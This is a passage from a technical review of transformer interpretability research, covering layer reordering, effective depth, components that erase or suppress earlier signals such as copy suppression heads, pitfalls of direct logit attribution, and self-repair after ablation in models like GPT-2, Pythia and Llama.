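The side-by-side test is the most relevant to revision, because the layers in it can't respond to one another. As more layers ran this way, scores fell gradually on most benchmarks, with the exception of GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. In one problem about a shopper buying three sets of clothes, the altered model set up the right multiplications but miscalculated them, giving 50.50 for 16.50 × 3 and 142 for 42 × 3. Under most of the changes, scores fell fastest on GSM8K and the ARC science questions, and held up better on common-sense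 tests such as HellaSwag.

Sun and colleagues conclude that mathematical and reasoning tasks depend more on the order of the layers. That is plausible, but the test formats also differ. GSM8K requires a long written answer in which one wrong digit can spoil the result, while HellaSwag only requires the model to rank a few given endings.

They also see the benefit of running the side-by-side layers three times as a sign that some layers contribute only after others have. But the extra rounds may help simply because averaging the results of M layers divides each contribution by M. A single round then adds only a fraction of the usual total, and more rounds make up the difference. The best number of rounds did grow roughly in proportion to the number of layers, as we would expect if this were the reason.

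Reordering layers hurt Pythia 6.9B's performance more than that of Llama 2 or Mistral 7B. *When Does Depth Help?* (2026) reports a test on models that make predictions from tables of data. Shuffling the layers cut average accuracy from 0.806 to 0.650, and reversing them cut it to 0.682. The reversal included the sensitive layers at both ends, which may explain some of the drop.

### Contributions before and after the middle

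*Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) examines what each layer adds and what that addition affects. The paper mainly tests Llama 3.1 70B, but also covers other Llama 3.1 models and Qwen 3. Most of the results come from only ten GSM8K problems.

The length of each contribution to the residual stream, relative to the stream's length at that point, stays fairly steady through the first half of Llama 3.1 70B, drops sharply near the middle, and rises again in the last few layers. Some decline is expected because the stream gets longer as layers add to it. Training could offset this by enlarging the later layers' weights, but weight decay discourages that. Neither the stream's growth nor weight decay explains why the drop is so abrupt.

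The cosine similarity between a contribution and the stream changes sign at about the same place. It is near zero in the first layer, mostly positive in the next few, and mostly negative through the rest of the first half, then turns positive around the middle. Csordás and colleagues interpret a negative value as a sign that the contribution erases features, and a positive value as a sign that it strengthens them.

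This is the broadest sign of erasure in a large model, but it doesn't identify any specific feature that a layer erased. A contribution that points against the whole stream can shorten the total without cancelling any particular earlier result. The researchers also caution that models probably store many features in overlapping directions, which blurs the measure, and that a layer that erases one feature while writing another may not show up in it.

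Next they skipped layers. For each skipped layer s, they measured how much the contribution of every later layer l changed:

change = |contribution of l − contribution of l without s| / |contribution of l|

Skipping a layer in the first half of the model greatly changed the contributions of the layers after it, while skipping one in the second half changed them little. Both affected the output at the current token about equally, so the second-half layers matter for the prediction but mostly don't build on one another.

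Csordás and colleagues also skipped a layer only up to some position in the text and looked at the tokens after it. Skipping a layer in the second half of the network had almost no effect on those tokens, apart from a few layers at the very top. Later tokens therefore seem to make little use of what most second-half layers write at earlier positions. The logit lens readout also starts to approach the final output around the midpoint, and the researchers conclude from both results that the second half mainly refines the probabilities of the current token.

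The value reported for each pair of layers is the largest change over all prompts and positions, chosen to catch dependencies that arise only rarely. The low values in the second half are more convincing as a result, since even the extreme cases were small, but a single unusual token could produce the high values in the first half.

The pattern also appeared in the 8B and 405B Llama models and, less strongly, in the smaller Qwen 3 models. In Qwen 3 32B, however, the early layers hardly depended on one another's outputs at earlier tokens, and the model began to combine information across tokens only around layer 40. *From Words to Amino Acids* (2026) also reports that late layers had weak effects in models trained on protein sequences, although the division was less sharp in one of them, ESM3.

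In a last experiment, the researchers trained linear maps to predict the residual stream of Qwen 2.5 14B from that of the shallower 1.5B model, for every pair of layers. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, as if the larger model had stretched the same computation over more layers. The researchers tested only this pair of models, and they note that deeper models perform better even after controlling for width.

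### Do harder questions use more layers?

A question such as "In which country was the author of this novel born?" has two steps, and the second depends on the first. A layer's result is available only to later layers, so a model that solves such a question in one pass should do the second step in a later layer than the first. The model should therefore make more use of late layers when a question has more steps.

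To test this, Csordás and colleagues computed a depth score

d = Σ l · e(l) / Σ e(l)

where e(l) is the effect of skipping layer l on later tokens. The score is the average layer number, weighted by importance. They used 20 examples for each difficulty level of MATH, a set of mathematics problems, and 20 for each number of steps in MQuAKE, a set of questions that link several facts. The score did not rise with difficulty or with the number of steps.

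They also replaced the residual stream at one token with an uninformative average, one layer at a time, to find out up to which layer the model needed that token. In an arithmetic problem, all the tokens mattered until about the middle layer, and the model needed tokens from later steps no deeper into the model than the others. They infer that the models don't break a problem into parts and combine the results within a single forward pass.

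The inference goes further than the evidence. Twenty examples per level may be too few to detect a modest shift. The depth score counts only effects on later tokens, so it would miss extra processing at the answer position. A hard MATH problem also isn't necessarily hard at every token of its written solution. Csordás and colleagues acknowledge that they can't explain how the models solve such problems. Small transformers that they trained from scratch on arithmetic used more layers for deeper steps, so the fixed depth isn't a necessary feature of transformers.

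Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, repeated much of the study on Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. They defined effective depth as the layer where the average cosine turns from negative to positive. In the 64-layer 32B model, this was layer 43 on HellaSwag and layer 46 on both GSM8K and AIME, a much harder mathematics contest. Versions trained on long chains of thought from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 used no more of their depth. Hu and colleagues therefore attribute these models' better reasoning to the longer text they write.

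But the measures are not very reliable, as the researchers acknowledge. For one of the 1.5B models, a measure based on the logit lens put the effective depth at layer 20 on one task, layer 1 on another and layer 24 on the third.

Curth, Lawrence and colleagues at Microsoft published a partial rebuttal, *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?*, in April 2026. They objected that earlier studies had defined difficulty loosely and averaged over many answer tokens. They generated short family stories in which the model must link 2 to 10 relations to name a final one, such as "grandson". Each answer was a single token, so the model had to do all of the work before it produced any text.

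In most of the smaller models, the logit lens showed the right answer rising at the same layer for short and long stories. In Llama 3.1 8B, Phi-4-Reasoning and two 7B Qwen models, it rose several layers earlier for the short ones. The researchers also used activation patching, changing one relation in a story and then restoring its vector at different layers. This showed that the information left its original position earlier in longer stories, so the models generally used more layers to combine the relations. Models fine-tuned on the task adapted their depth more clearly, most of all when fine-tuning changed every weight. Those models also lost their general ability to produce language.

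Curth and colleagues call their evidence from ordinary pretrained models limited, which seems right, but it is enough to show that the result of Csordás and colleagues doesn't hold for every model and task. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025) gives another reason for caution, which is that late layers can look dispensable on one measure and essential on another. In its pruning tests, the early layers mattered most for assigning probabilities to text, while reasoning and generation relied on the middle and deep layers.

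The family stories also don't fit neatly with the idea of a sharpening stage, because the final layers of almost all the models made the probabilities less concentrated. On the ten-step stories, the intermediate layers of Phi-4-Reasoning gave the right answer up to half the time, but the last layer did so only 10% of the time, and its top prediction was often a blank to be filled in. The researchers suspect that this is partly because they didn't use the prompt format the model was trained on. Here later layers did replace a correct answer, apparently because another prediction better fit the expected form of the text.

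### Predictable and unpredictable parts of an update

A cosine with the whole stream treats each contribution as a single piece. Yoo (2026), in *On the Geometric Structure of Layer Updates in Deep Language Models*, splits it in two. For each sampled token, Yoo looked up the 64 tokens with the most similar vectors at the same layer. A simple map T, fitted to how those tokens changed from this layer to the next, then gives a prediction for the sampled token. The remainder is

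r = h(l+1) − T(h(l))

The predicted change pointed in almost the same direction as the actual change, while the remainder often pointed more than 60 degrees away from the actual change. Yoo calls the predicted part dominant. The map is fitted separately around each token, so the tokens do not all share one predicted direction.

Yoo then replaced the layer's real output with T(h) and ran the rest of the model. The final probabilities tended to change more when the fit was worse, with a rank correlation of 0.80 to 0.91 in four small Pythia models but only 0.32 in DistilGPT2. Yoo concludes that the computation that matters for the output is concentrated in the remainder.

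The correlation doesn't establish this. Leaving out a larger part of a layer's output should change the result more, whatever that part contains, so a fair test would compare the remainder with random vectors of the same length. Yoo's figures are also evidence against it. In one comparison, the simple maps missed the next layer's vector by 41% on average, yet the final probabilities barely changed (a KL divergence of 0.0036, where 0 means no difference), so the predictable part was enough to preserve most of the output. Yoo acknowledges that the remainder depends on the kind of map, and that a more flexible map would leave less of it.

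### Refinement and circuits

Lad and colleagues describe a tension between the iterative inference hypothesis and the circuit view, which holds that specialized components such as induction heads do particular jobs in a set order. Models' tolerance of layer swaps seems to favour iterative inference, but the two views conflict less than they appear to.

A circuit may connect layers that are far apart. Csordás and colleagues removed one layer's contribution from the input of each later layer, one at a time, and kept the change from spreading further. On later tokens, most pairs of layers showed little direct dependence, but a few showed a strong one, and those layers were not always close together. If an induction head sits ten layers above the head it relies on, swapping adjacent layers anywhere between them keeps the two heads in order. Shuffling the whole middle of the network is much more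 likely to break the circuit. The order of a few pairs of layers can therefore matter a lot even when the order of most pairs does not.

Layers also do different kinds of work at different depths. Lad and colleagues swapped adjacent layers in GPT-2 XL and Pythia 1.4B and compared their contributions with those in the intact model. Before the middle of the model, when an MLP ran one position early, its output was closer to the usual output of the layer it displaced than to its own. Its contribution therefore depended on the state of the stream, and the two layers' roles overlapped. After the middle, MLPs made their usual contributions even when moved, and these had little in common with their neighbours' contributions.

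So a late layer can be specialized even if moving it does little harm. If one MLP raises the logits of verbs and the next lowers those of rare names, they do different jobs, but neither depends on the other's output. This agrees with the finding that late layers in Llama 3.1 70B affect the output without affecting each other much. It also narrows down where revision could take place, because a layer that responds to an earlier result must depend on it, and most of the dependence between layers in Llama 3.1 70B is in the first half, where the cosines also suggest erasure.

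Refinement sometimes requires layers to run in a fixed order. In *When Does Depth Matter For In-Context Learning?*, Raj and Reddy (2026) analysed simplified transformers that must infer a hidden variable from the examples in a prompt. A single layer is optimal when the variable's possible values follow a bell curve. But when the values form a tree, with broad groups that divide into narrower ones, several layers do better because each can refine the coarser estimate from the layers before it, so their order can't be changed.

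Rahmani, McLeish and colleagues (2026), in *Library of Layers (LoL)*, present a model that selects which layer to run next for each input. On sudoku and maze puzzles, it used different layer orders for different solution strategies, and when the researchers imposed an order, the model applied the corresponding strategy. An ordinary transformer runs its layers in the order used during training, whatever the task.

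## Components that erase or suppress what earlier ones wrote

The negative cosines in the first half of Llama 3.1 70B suggest erasure, but they don't identify the signals that one component wrote and another removed. Researchers have traced such signals in two much smaller models. In the first, a group of attention heads cancels most of what one earlier head wrote. In the second, a head lowers the scores of words that earlier components would otherwise cause the model to repeat.

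### A signal that lasts two layers

*An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (Janiak, Rager and colleagues, 2023) studies GELU-4L, a research model with four layers, eight attention heads per layer and a stream of 512 numbers per token. It defines erasure as a process in which a component writes a vector to the stream, later components use it, and another component then reads the vector and writes its negative.

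To measure how much of a contribution is left at a later point, they used the projection ratio:

PR(a, b) = (a · b) / |b|²

where b is the contribution and a is the residual stream at that point. A ratio of 1 means that the stream still contains the full contribution, and a ratio of 0 means that nothing is left in that direction. If a layer adds (0, 2) and the stream later stands at (1.5, 0.5), the ratio is 1/4, so a quarter of the contribution remains.

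On 300 random samples of training text, the clearest case of erasure was L0H2 (head 2 in layer 0, counting from zero). Its ratio rose to about 1 when it wrote to the stream, stayed close to 1 through layer 1, and fell to 0.12 after the attention heads of layer 2. Six of the eight heads in layer 2 wrote in the opposite direction to L0H2, and together they removed a median of 90.7% of its contribution. The middle half of cases ranged from 70% to 113%, so the heads sometimes removed more than L0H2 had written.

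Heads that write the same vector on every input could produce these ratios without responding to L0H2. To test for a response, Janiak and colleagues subtracted L0H2's contribution from the input that the six heads use to compute their values, and left their attention unchanged. This raised the ratio after layer 2's attention from 0.12 to 0.91. They estimate that about 85% of the erasure in that layer depends on reading L0H2's output. They did not identify which components use the signal before it is removed, so the middle step of their definition remains an assumption in this case.

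### How erasure misleads direct logit attribution

Direct logit attribution is a common way to find which components support an answer. It multiplies each component's contribution by the unembedding to get the amount that component adds to each token's logit. It therefore measures only a component's direct effect, not what later components do in response.

Suppose an early head adds 3 to a token's logit, and later heads read that write and add −2.7. Direct logit attribution would show a large positive contribution from the early head and a large negative one from the later heads, although the net effect is only 0.3. If an experimenter ablated the early head, the later heads would have nothing to cancel, so the logit would fall by only 0.3. Both attribution values are correct as direct effects, but they don't show that the early head matters a lot for the answer, or that the model weighed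 evidence for and against it.

GELU-4L shows the same pattern. Janiak and colleagues took the model's top two tokens at every position in 30 random texts and calculated how much L0H2 added to the gap between the two tokens' logits. They did the same for the part of the six later heads' output that depends on L0H2. The two contributions had a correlation of −0.70, and on average the later heads cancelled about 61% of L0H2's apparent contribution.

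The researchers then constructed prompts on which the method would fail. They looked for tokens whose unembedding vectors point in a similar direction to L0H2's output, and wrote a prompt for each that makes it the natural next word:

| Prompt | Top token | Second token | Logit gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the | bottom | top | 1.07 |
| I went to university at Michigan | State | University | 1.89 |
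| class MyClass: (new line) def | two underscores | get | 3.02 |
| The church I go to is the Seventh-day Adventist | Church | church | 0.94 |

On all four prompts, direct logit attribution attributes a sizeable part of the top-ranked token's lead to L0H2. When Janiak and colleagues replaced the head's input with 300 unrelated texts, its score for "bottom" over "top" on the first prompt stayed about the same. The head therefore pushes toward "bottom" whatever the text is about, rather than reading "top" in the prompt and inferring its opposite. Four other heads with high scores on these prompts lost most of their apparent effect in the same test, as expected of heads that use the prompt. The researchers recommend averaging over prompts with different correct answers and confirming results with activation patching.

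Large opposing contributions are common in other models too. Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, added up the contributions of individual neurons and attention channels (single dimensions of a head's output) in 18 models with up to 7 billion parameters. The contributions against the predicted token totalled a median of seven times the net contribution in its favour. Two components can oppose each other without either responding to the other, so large direct effects need a causal test to show erasure.

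### Name movers and negative heads

GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) examined how it completes sentences about two people, such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The right answer is "Mary", the name that occurs only once. Across 100,000 such sentences, the model gave the right name a higher logit than the other name 99.3% of the time, and the average difference was 3.56.

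Wang and colleagues traced most of this behaviour to a circuit of 26 heads. At the second "John", some heads detect that the name has occurred before. Heads in layers 7 and 8 carry this information to the last token of the prompt, where it steers the attention of the "name mover" heads away from "John". The three main name movers, in layers 9 and 10, then attend mostly to "Mary" and raise its logit.

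To find the heads that affect the answer directly, the researchers replaced each head's output with its output on a sentence with three unrelated names. They did this only on the direct route to the logits, so the change did not affect later heads. Replacing a name mover's output reduced the lead of "Mary", but replacing that of L10H7 or L11H10 increased it. These two negative heads also attend to names, but they lower the logits of those names. Wang and colleagues speculated that the negative heads let the model "hedge" against confident mistakes. In the same study, ablating the name movers did little harm because other heads took over the copying, an example of self-repair.

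### Copy suppression

A head that reliably works against the right answer looks like a defect if one considers only this task. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, therefore studied L10H7 on ordinary web text. They found that its main job is to lower the score of words that the model is about to repeat, in three steps:

1. Earlier components predict a token that already occurs in the text. After "All's fair in love and", they predict another "love".
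2. L10H7 attends back to the earlier "love", because its query at the current position reflects the prediction.
3. It writes a vector that lowers the logit of "love", which leaves more probability for "war".

On the phrase "Millions of Adobe users picked easy-to-guess", L10H7 lowers the model's prediction of a second "Adobe". The correct next word is "passwords". The same rule explains the head's behaviour on the name task, where the name movers predict "Mary". Because "Mary" occurs earlier in the sentence, L10H7 lowers that prediction too, though not by enough to change the model's answer.

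The head's weights fit this account. For about 85% of the vocabulary, when the head attends to a token, that token is among the ten whose logits it lowers most. For about 96%, a query built from a predicted token matches that token's key better than any other key.

To find out how much of the head's behaviour copy suppression explains, McDougall and colleagues deleted everything else the head does. They kept its output only from the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly at that point. Of that output, they kept only the part that lowers the attended token's own logit. They then measured how far the model's predictions were from those of the intact model, using the KL divergence D:

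share explained = 1 − D(only copy suppression kept) / D(head's direct effect replaced by its average)

The result was 76.9%. A measure based on the absolute change in loss gives only 45%, partly because it counts cases where the head changes the probability of an unlikely token. L10H7 had the highest share, but the same procedure preserved more than half of the effect of many other heads in the last layers, so a fairly high share is not unique to copy suppression.

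The second step is the weakest part of the account. When the researchers recalculated the head's attention using only the part of the stream that represents the predicted token, they recovered 25% of its effect. They recovered 61% after adding related words and adjusting the scores for each token. Other information in the stream also influences where the head attends, but they could not identify it.

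### Checking, calibration or freeing space

Both models contain heads whose contribution depends on what an earlier component wrote. There are at least three ways to interpret this, and they make different predictions:

| Interpretation | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Checking | The later component lowers wrong candidates more than equally strong right ones |
| Calibration | It lowers strong candidates whether they are right or wrong, especially very confident ones |
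| Freeing space | It removes a signal after other components have used it, and later components reuse the space |

L10H7 checks whether a predicted next word has already occurred, but not whether repeating it would be correct. On the name task, it suppresses the right answer. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, found copy suppression heads in the circuits that Pythia models use for the same task, but there the heads suppress the wrong answer. Both names are strongly predicted before these heads act, and the heads mainly suppress the one that occurs twice. The same kind of head can therefore help or hurt on the same task, depending on which name the earlier components favour.

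A head can suppress copying without reading what the copying heads write. In *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025), small models trained to sort lists developed copy-suppressing heads in the same layer as the copying heads, so the suppressing heads can't be correcting the copying heads' output. They slightly adjust the strength of the copying.

That result favours calibration, as does the training loss, which is −log p, where p is the probability the model gives the true token. Raising p from 99% to 99.9% lowers the loss by only 0.009, but if the model is confident in a wrong answer and p falls from 1% to 0.1%, the loss rises by 2.3. A component that makes confident predictions less confident can therefore lower the average loss even if it often lowers the probability of the right token.

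McDougall and colleagues found that L10H7 spreads the model's probabilities more widely, whereas most heads concentrate them. The head was also unusual in reducing a measure of overconfidence, although in one sentence of their appendix they report the opposite effect, that removing it makes the model underconfident. They caution that better calibration may be a side effect of suppressing copies.

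In larger models, the final layer seems to have a similar effect. *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* (Lv, Chen and Zhang, 2024) tested GPT-2 models, a 1.3-billion-parameter OPT model and the 7B version of Llama 2 on questions such as the capital of a country. The last layer's attention heads added frequent tokens to the stream, and its MLP moved the stream toward an average token, which lowered the correct answer's score. Lv and colleagues call this an anti-overconfidence mechanism. Their result shows that the layer doesn't lower only wrong answers, but because it measures the effect on correct answers, it can't show whether wrong answers fall by as much.

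McDougall and colleagues proposed testing why negative heads form by looking at when they appear during training. If they exist to counter careless copying, they should develop along with the copying heads. In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) tracked how three Pythia models performed on the name task during training. After 2,000 of 143,000 steps, the 160-million-parameter model chose the right name only 32% of the time, worse than guessing. A set of heads was already copying the repeated name, and replacing their output with an average shifted the model's preference toward the right name.

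The head that later suppresses the repeated name most strongly was almost inactive at that point. Less than 1% of its attention went to the second mention of the name, compared with 85% a thousand training steps later. When Dahiya and Blondin transplanted the head's final weights into the early model, it chose the right name 69% of the time. The transplant also raised accuracy well above chance in the 410-million and 1-billion-parameter models.

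Suppression developed after copying, which fits the idea that it develops to counter copying. The early mistakes don't look like overconfidence, since the model gave the repeated name a probability of only 2.4% on average. But this evidence comes from a single task, and the head may have developed in response to other kinds of text. Dahiya and Blondin say they can't explain why copying develops first.

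The most natural interpretation of the erasure in GELU-4L is that it frees space. The later heads remove nearly all of L0H2's signal, including a part that does not vary with the text, so the removal is unlikely to depend on what the signal represents. Elhage and colleagues had earlier reported hints of such clearing. Confirming this interpretation would require showing that later components reuse the cleared directions, or that they work less well when the old signal stays in place. Janiak and colleagues prevented much of the removal, but they measured only how much of the signal remained, not whether the model's predictions got worse.

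### Evidence from larger models

Evidence from larger models is less detailed, except for adjacent-layer correction, which concerns whole layers. McDougall and colleagues found the attention pattern of copy suppression in two GPT-2 Medium heads, and weaker instances of copy suppression in Pythia. Tigges and colleagues identified copy suppression heads in circuits of models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. In the 6.9- and 12-billion-parameter Pythia models, Dahiya and Blondin found that disrupting the second mention of the name helps early in training and hurts at the end, but they did not trace this change to particular heads.

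Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, examined MLP neurons in OPT models with up to 66 billion parameters. In the first half of the layers, they found neurons that respond only to one word and its variants. More than 80% of these neurons lower the score of the token that activates them. One in the largest model responds to "weather", raises the scores of "patterns" and "conditions", and lowers the score of "weather". Voita and colleagues conclude that the models explicitly remove the identity of the current word as they build a prediction of the next one. But a word rarely follows itself, so lowering its score would improve the prediction even if the residual stream had space to spare.

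In newer models, opposition is more typical of late layers. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025) compared the direction each neuron detects with the direction it writes, in 12 models with up to 9 billion parameters. The median cosine between the two directions was positive in the early-middle layers and negative in the last ones, so neurons there tend to reduce what they detect. This comparison uses only the weights, which can mislead. For example, one neuron in OLMo-7B should reduce the word "again", judging by its weights, but strengthens it in some contexts where the word is a plausible continuation. The paper's term "double checking" refers to a neuron that tests for one concept in two ways before it activates, not to a model that rechecks an earlier result.

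*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) reports that almost all neurons that activate very frequently have nearly opposite input and output weights. Because these neurons are active on a large share of all tokens, they are more likely to be doing routine maintenance of the stream than responding to occasional errors.

Oskin looked directly for components that suppress a particular rival answer. He compared pairs of contexts that end in the same four tokens but lead to different confident predictions. In at least 95% of pairs, the losing token had net support, but less than the winner. Removing the components that most suppressed the losing token made it win in 8–26% of pairs, but those components suppressed it no more than they suppressed any other token. He interprets most of the cancelling contributions as upkeep of the residual stream. However, the six models tested included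 GPT-2 small, which contains L10H7, so the test can miss a head that acts only on repeated words.

Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, found that Gemma 3 12B handles negation mostly by weakening its retrieval of the negated answer, rather than retrieving that answer and then excluding it. When the model is asked to name a city that is *not* the capital of Spain, heads that normally retrieve "Madrid" attend less to "Spain", other heads strengthen the general category of cities, and MLP neurons promote a default alternative such as "Paris".

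This method often fails. Eight models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, gave the same answer to the negated question in 37–71% of the cases where they had answered the original question correctly. The six open models repeated their original answer more often when they were more confident in it. If they were using that answer to decide what to exclude, greater confidence should have made it easier to exclude.

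## How later layers make up for removed components

When an experimenter ablates a component, the prediction often worsens less than the component's direct effect would suggest. Sometimes a later component was cancelling part of the ablated one's output, as in copy suppression, and now has less to cancel. Other times, a later component adds support that it didn't give before. Researchers call both effects self-repair. Self-repair shows that later layers respond to the state of the residual stream, but the evidence comes from networks with components removed, and part of the effect involves no response by any later component.

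### Backup heads

The first clear case came from the name task. Wang and colleagues had found the three main name movers in GPT-2 small, the heads that copy "Mary" to the output. To check whether they had missed any others, they ablated all three at once, replacing each head's output with its average over sentences of the same form with three unrelated names. This removes the name but keeps the information that a name should come next. The ablation reduced the lead of "Mary" over "John" by only 5%.

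They then searched again for heads with a direct effect on the logits and picked the eight strongest new ones, which they called backup name movers. In the undamaged model, four of these heads behave much like the name movers, two attend equally to both names and copy both, one attends more to the first "John", and one seems to follow the subjects of clauses.

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measured this handover on the same circuit. When they ablated the name movers, the backup heads' combined contribution to the lead rose from 0.57 to 1.68, and the lead itself fell only from 2.57 to 2.29. Holding the backups at their usual outputs after the ablation lowered the lead by another 0.57. That is about half of the backups' increase, so other components probably made up some of the difference. The negative heads L10H7 and L11H10, which subtract less from the lead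 once the name movers are gone, are likely two of these components. McDougall and colleagues attribute 39% of the repair on this task to these two heads.

### The Hydra effect

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, looked for the same behaviour in a larger model, with 32 layers and 7 billion parameters, from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played (baseball). They measured each layer's direct effect on the model's top token with direct logit attribution. To measure the total effect, they replaced the layer's output with its output on other prompts and let the later layers run.

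For most prompts and layers, the total effect of ablating a layer was smaller than its direct effect. If later layers build on the ablated one, the damage should spread, and the total effect should be at least as large. To find out why it was smaller, McGrath and colleagues measured every layer's direct effect again after each ablation. In one example, after they ablated the attention heads of layer 18, those of layer 20 supported the top token much more strongly. The other attention layers hardly changed. The researchers named this the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grew new heads to replace severed ones.

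The late MLPs also responded, but differently, as many of them lowered the leading token's logit in the undamaged model and lowered it less after the ablation. This offset part of the loss. Attention accounted for more of the compensation after ablations in early layers, but by layer 23 almost all of it came from the MLPs.

Together, the two responses restored about 70% of the lost logit at the middle layers, where they were strongest. On average, the repair was incomplete at every layer after the thirteenth. McGrath and colleagues also report that compensation explains 92% of the variance at layer 23, which describes how closely the response tracked the size of the damage from prompt to prompt, not how much it restored.

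### Repair on ordinary text

Factual prompts and name puzzles are narrow tests, and removing a whole layer is a large change. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single attention heads on ordinary text, using up to a million tokens per model. They tested GPT-2, Pythia and Llama models with up to 7 billion parameters. Their measure is

self-repair = change in the correct token's logit − change in the head's direct effect

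If a head adds 0.5 to the logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3.

A typical head has a large direct effect on only a few tokens, so Rushing and Nanda averaged over the 2% of tokens where each head's direct effect was largest. For many heads in the later layers of every model, the rest of the model partly made up for the ablation, leaving a small, noticeable loss.

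The amount of repair varies widely between tokens, which the averages do not show. For the same head, repair could be close to zero on one token and exceed the head's direct effect on another, where removing the head raised the correct token's logit. One head in Pythia-410M often had a large direct effect, but the change in the logit after its ablation was not clearly related to that effect. Rushing and Nanda do not give an overall rate of repair, because dividing by a direct effect close to zero produces extreme values. They concluded that it is unlikely that a single mechanism explains the repair.

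### Normalization

They also found repair where no later component could have caused it. In Pythia, the attention heads and the MLP of a layer work side by side, so a head in the last layer has nothing after it except the final normalization. This step divides the stream by a number proportional to its length. If ablating a head shrinks the stream's length from 10 to 8, every remaining contribution counts 10/8 = 1.25 times as much as before. With S for the length before the ablation and S′ for the length after it,

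change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

If the correct token's logit was 10 and the head supplied 3 of it, normalization scales the remaining 7 up to 8.75, so the logit falls by 1.25 instead of 3. If the head supplied only 1, the remaining 9 becomes 11.25, so removing the head raises the logit. Normalization alone can therefore make up for part of the head's contribution or more than all of it.

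Removing a component tends to shrink the stream because components that support the same token write in similar directions. The changes are smaller in practice than in this example, around 5% for one last-layer head in Pythia-160M. But even a scaling factor of 1.02 widens a gap of 10 between two logits by 0.2.

This effect depends on what replaces the head's output. For another Pythia-160M head, on the tokens where that head mattered most, the stream shrank in 91% of cases when the replacement was the head's output on another text, in 99% when it was an average, and in every case when it was zero.

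Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalization makes up for roughly 30% of a head's direct effect, averaged over many layers. They treat this figure as rough because they limited each token's value to between 0 and 100%. Later studies found a smaller role on other tasks. When Gong and colleagues fixed the normalization factors at their usual values, the backup heads kept about 80% of their growth in importance.

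Rescaling is the clearest example of repair that is only a side effect of the network's arithmetic. It raises the probability of whichever token still ranks highest, but it doesn't recover lost information.

### Neurons that stop erasing

The other mechanism Rushing and Nanda identified, which they call anti-erasure, involves MLP neurons that normally cancel part of a head's contribution, as the later heads in GELU-4L do. When the head is missing, these neurons have less to cancel.

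Researchers ablated a head just before the last MLP of Pythia-160M and, for each token, looked for the neuron in that MLP that made up for the most of the head's lost effect. On most tokens, that neuron had lowered the correct token's logit before the ablation and lowered it less afterward. In Llama-7B, the strongest of the layer's 11,008 neurons made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in more than 40% of cases.

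The neurons that compensate differ from text to text. In Pythia-160M, no single neuron was among the ten strongest on more than 16% of the tokens. About 40% of the neurons in the final layers also changed a little, and much of that change cancelled out. A few strong neurons are therefore only part of the explanation.

### Why repair might exist

Wang and colleagues suspected that the repair came from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network so that it learns not to depend on any one of them. But McGrath and colleagues found repair in a model that DeepMind had trained without dropout, so dropout isn't necessary for it. Repair looks like a waste of parameters, since a model in normal use never loses a layer. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training updates occasionally break a component, which would favor networks that can work without it, but they had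 no direct evidence for this "natural dropout".

The iterative inference hypothesis offers an explanation that doesn't require any damage during training. If each layer reduces the error left in the prediction, several heads may be able to correct the same error, and the earliest one leaves less of it for the others. When an experimenter removes that head, a later head corrects the error instead.

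Rushing and Nanda report several observations that fit the idea that a head holds back once its job is done. On general text, the backup name movers sometimes copy names in the undamaged model. They also copy names when they receive the version of the stream that the name movers normally read. One head in GPT-2 Medium had a weaker direct effect when the researchers added its own output to its input. However, other heads had a stronger effect under the same treatment, and the researchers' informal impression was that the model does not make up for removed induction heads.

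The hypothesis also implies that a backup should respond to the loss of a particular function rather than to damage in general. Gong and colleagues tested this by searching 5,000 random sets of three heads for the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth and in the damage their removal caused. Ablating the name movers triggered the backup heads, but ablating these matched sets did not.

A test in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues, November 2026) is harder to reconcile with the hypothesis. The researchers removed the output of the name-copying heads from the input of the backup heads in Pythia models, but left it in place for every other component. If the backups worked by reading whether the name is already in the stream, they should have contributed more. On average, their contributions stayed about the same or fell slightly, although they rose after a full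 ablation. The backups therefore seem to respond to changes that spread through other components, not directly to the missing name.

Self-repair moves the prediction back toward what it was before the ablation, whether or not that prediction was right. *Is One Layer Enough?* cites self-repair as evidence that later layers correct the errors of earlier ones, but this goes too far, because the "error" in these experiments is the researcher's removal of a component. Rushing and Nanda expect repair to occur for harmful heads too, so ablating a head that lowers the correct token's logit would raise that logit less than the head's direct effect suggests. None of these experiments tested whether later components respond differently to right and wrong contributions.

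### Less repair in larger models

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues also compared repair across six Pythia models on the name task. In each model, they ablated enough name-copying heads to remove about 0.8 logits of direct support for the right name, then divided the response into its sources:

| Model | Support removed | Suppression heads subtract less | Other heads and MLPs add | Normalization | Lead lost |
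|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.16 | 0.12 | −0.07 |
| 1B | 0.80 | −0.05 | 1.02 | 0.05 | −0.23 |
| 1.4B | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.03 | −0.03 |
| 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.48 |
| 6.9B | 0.83 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.56 |
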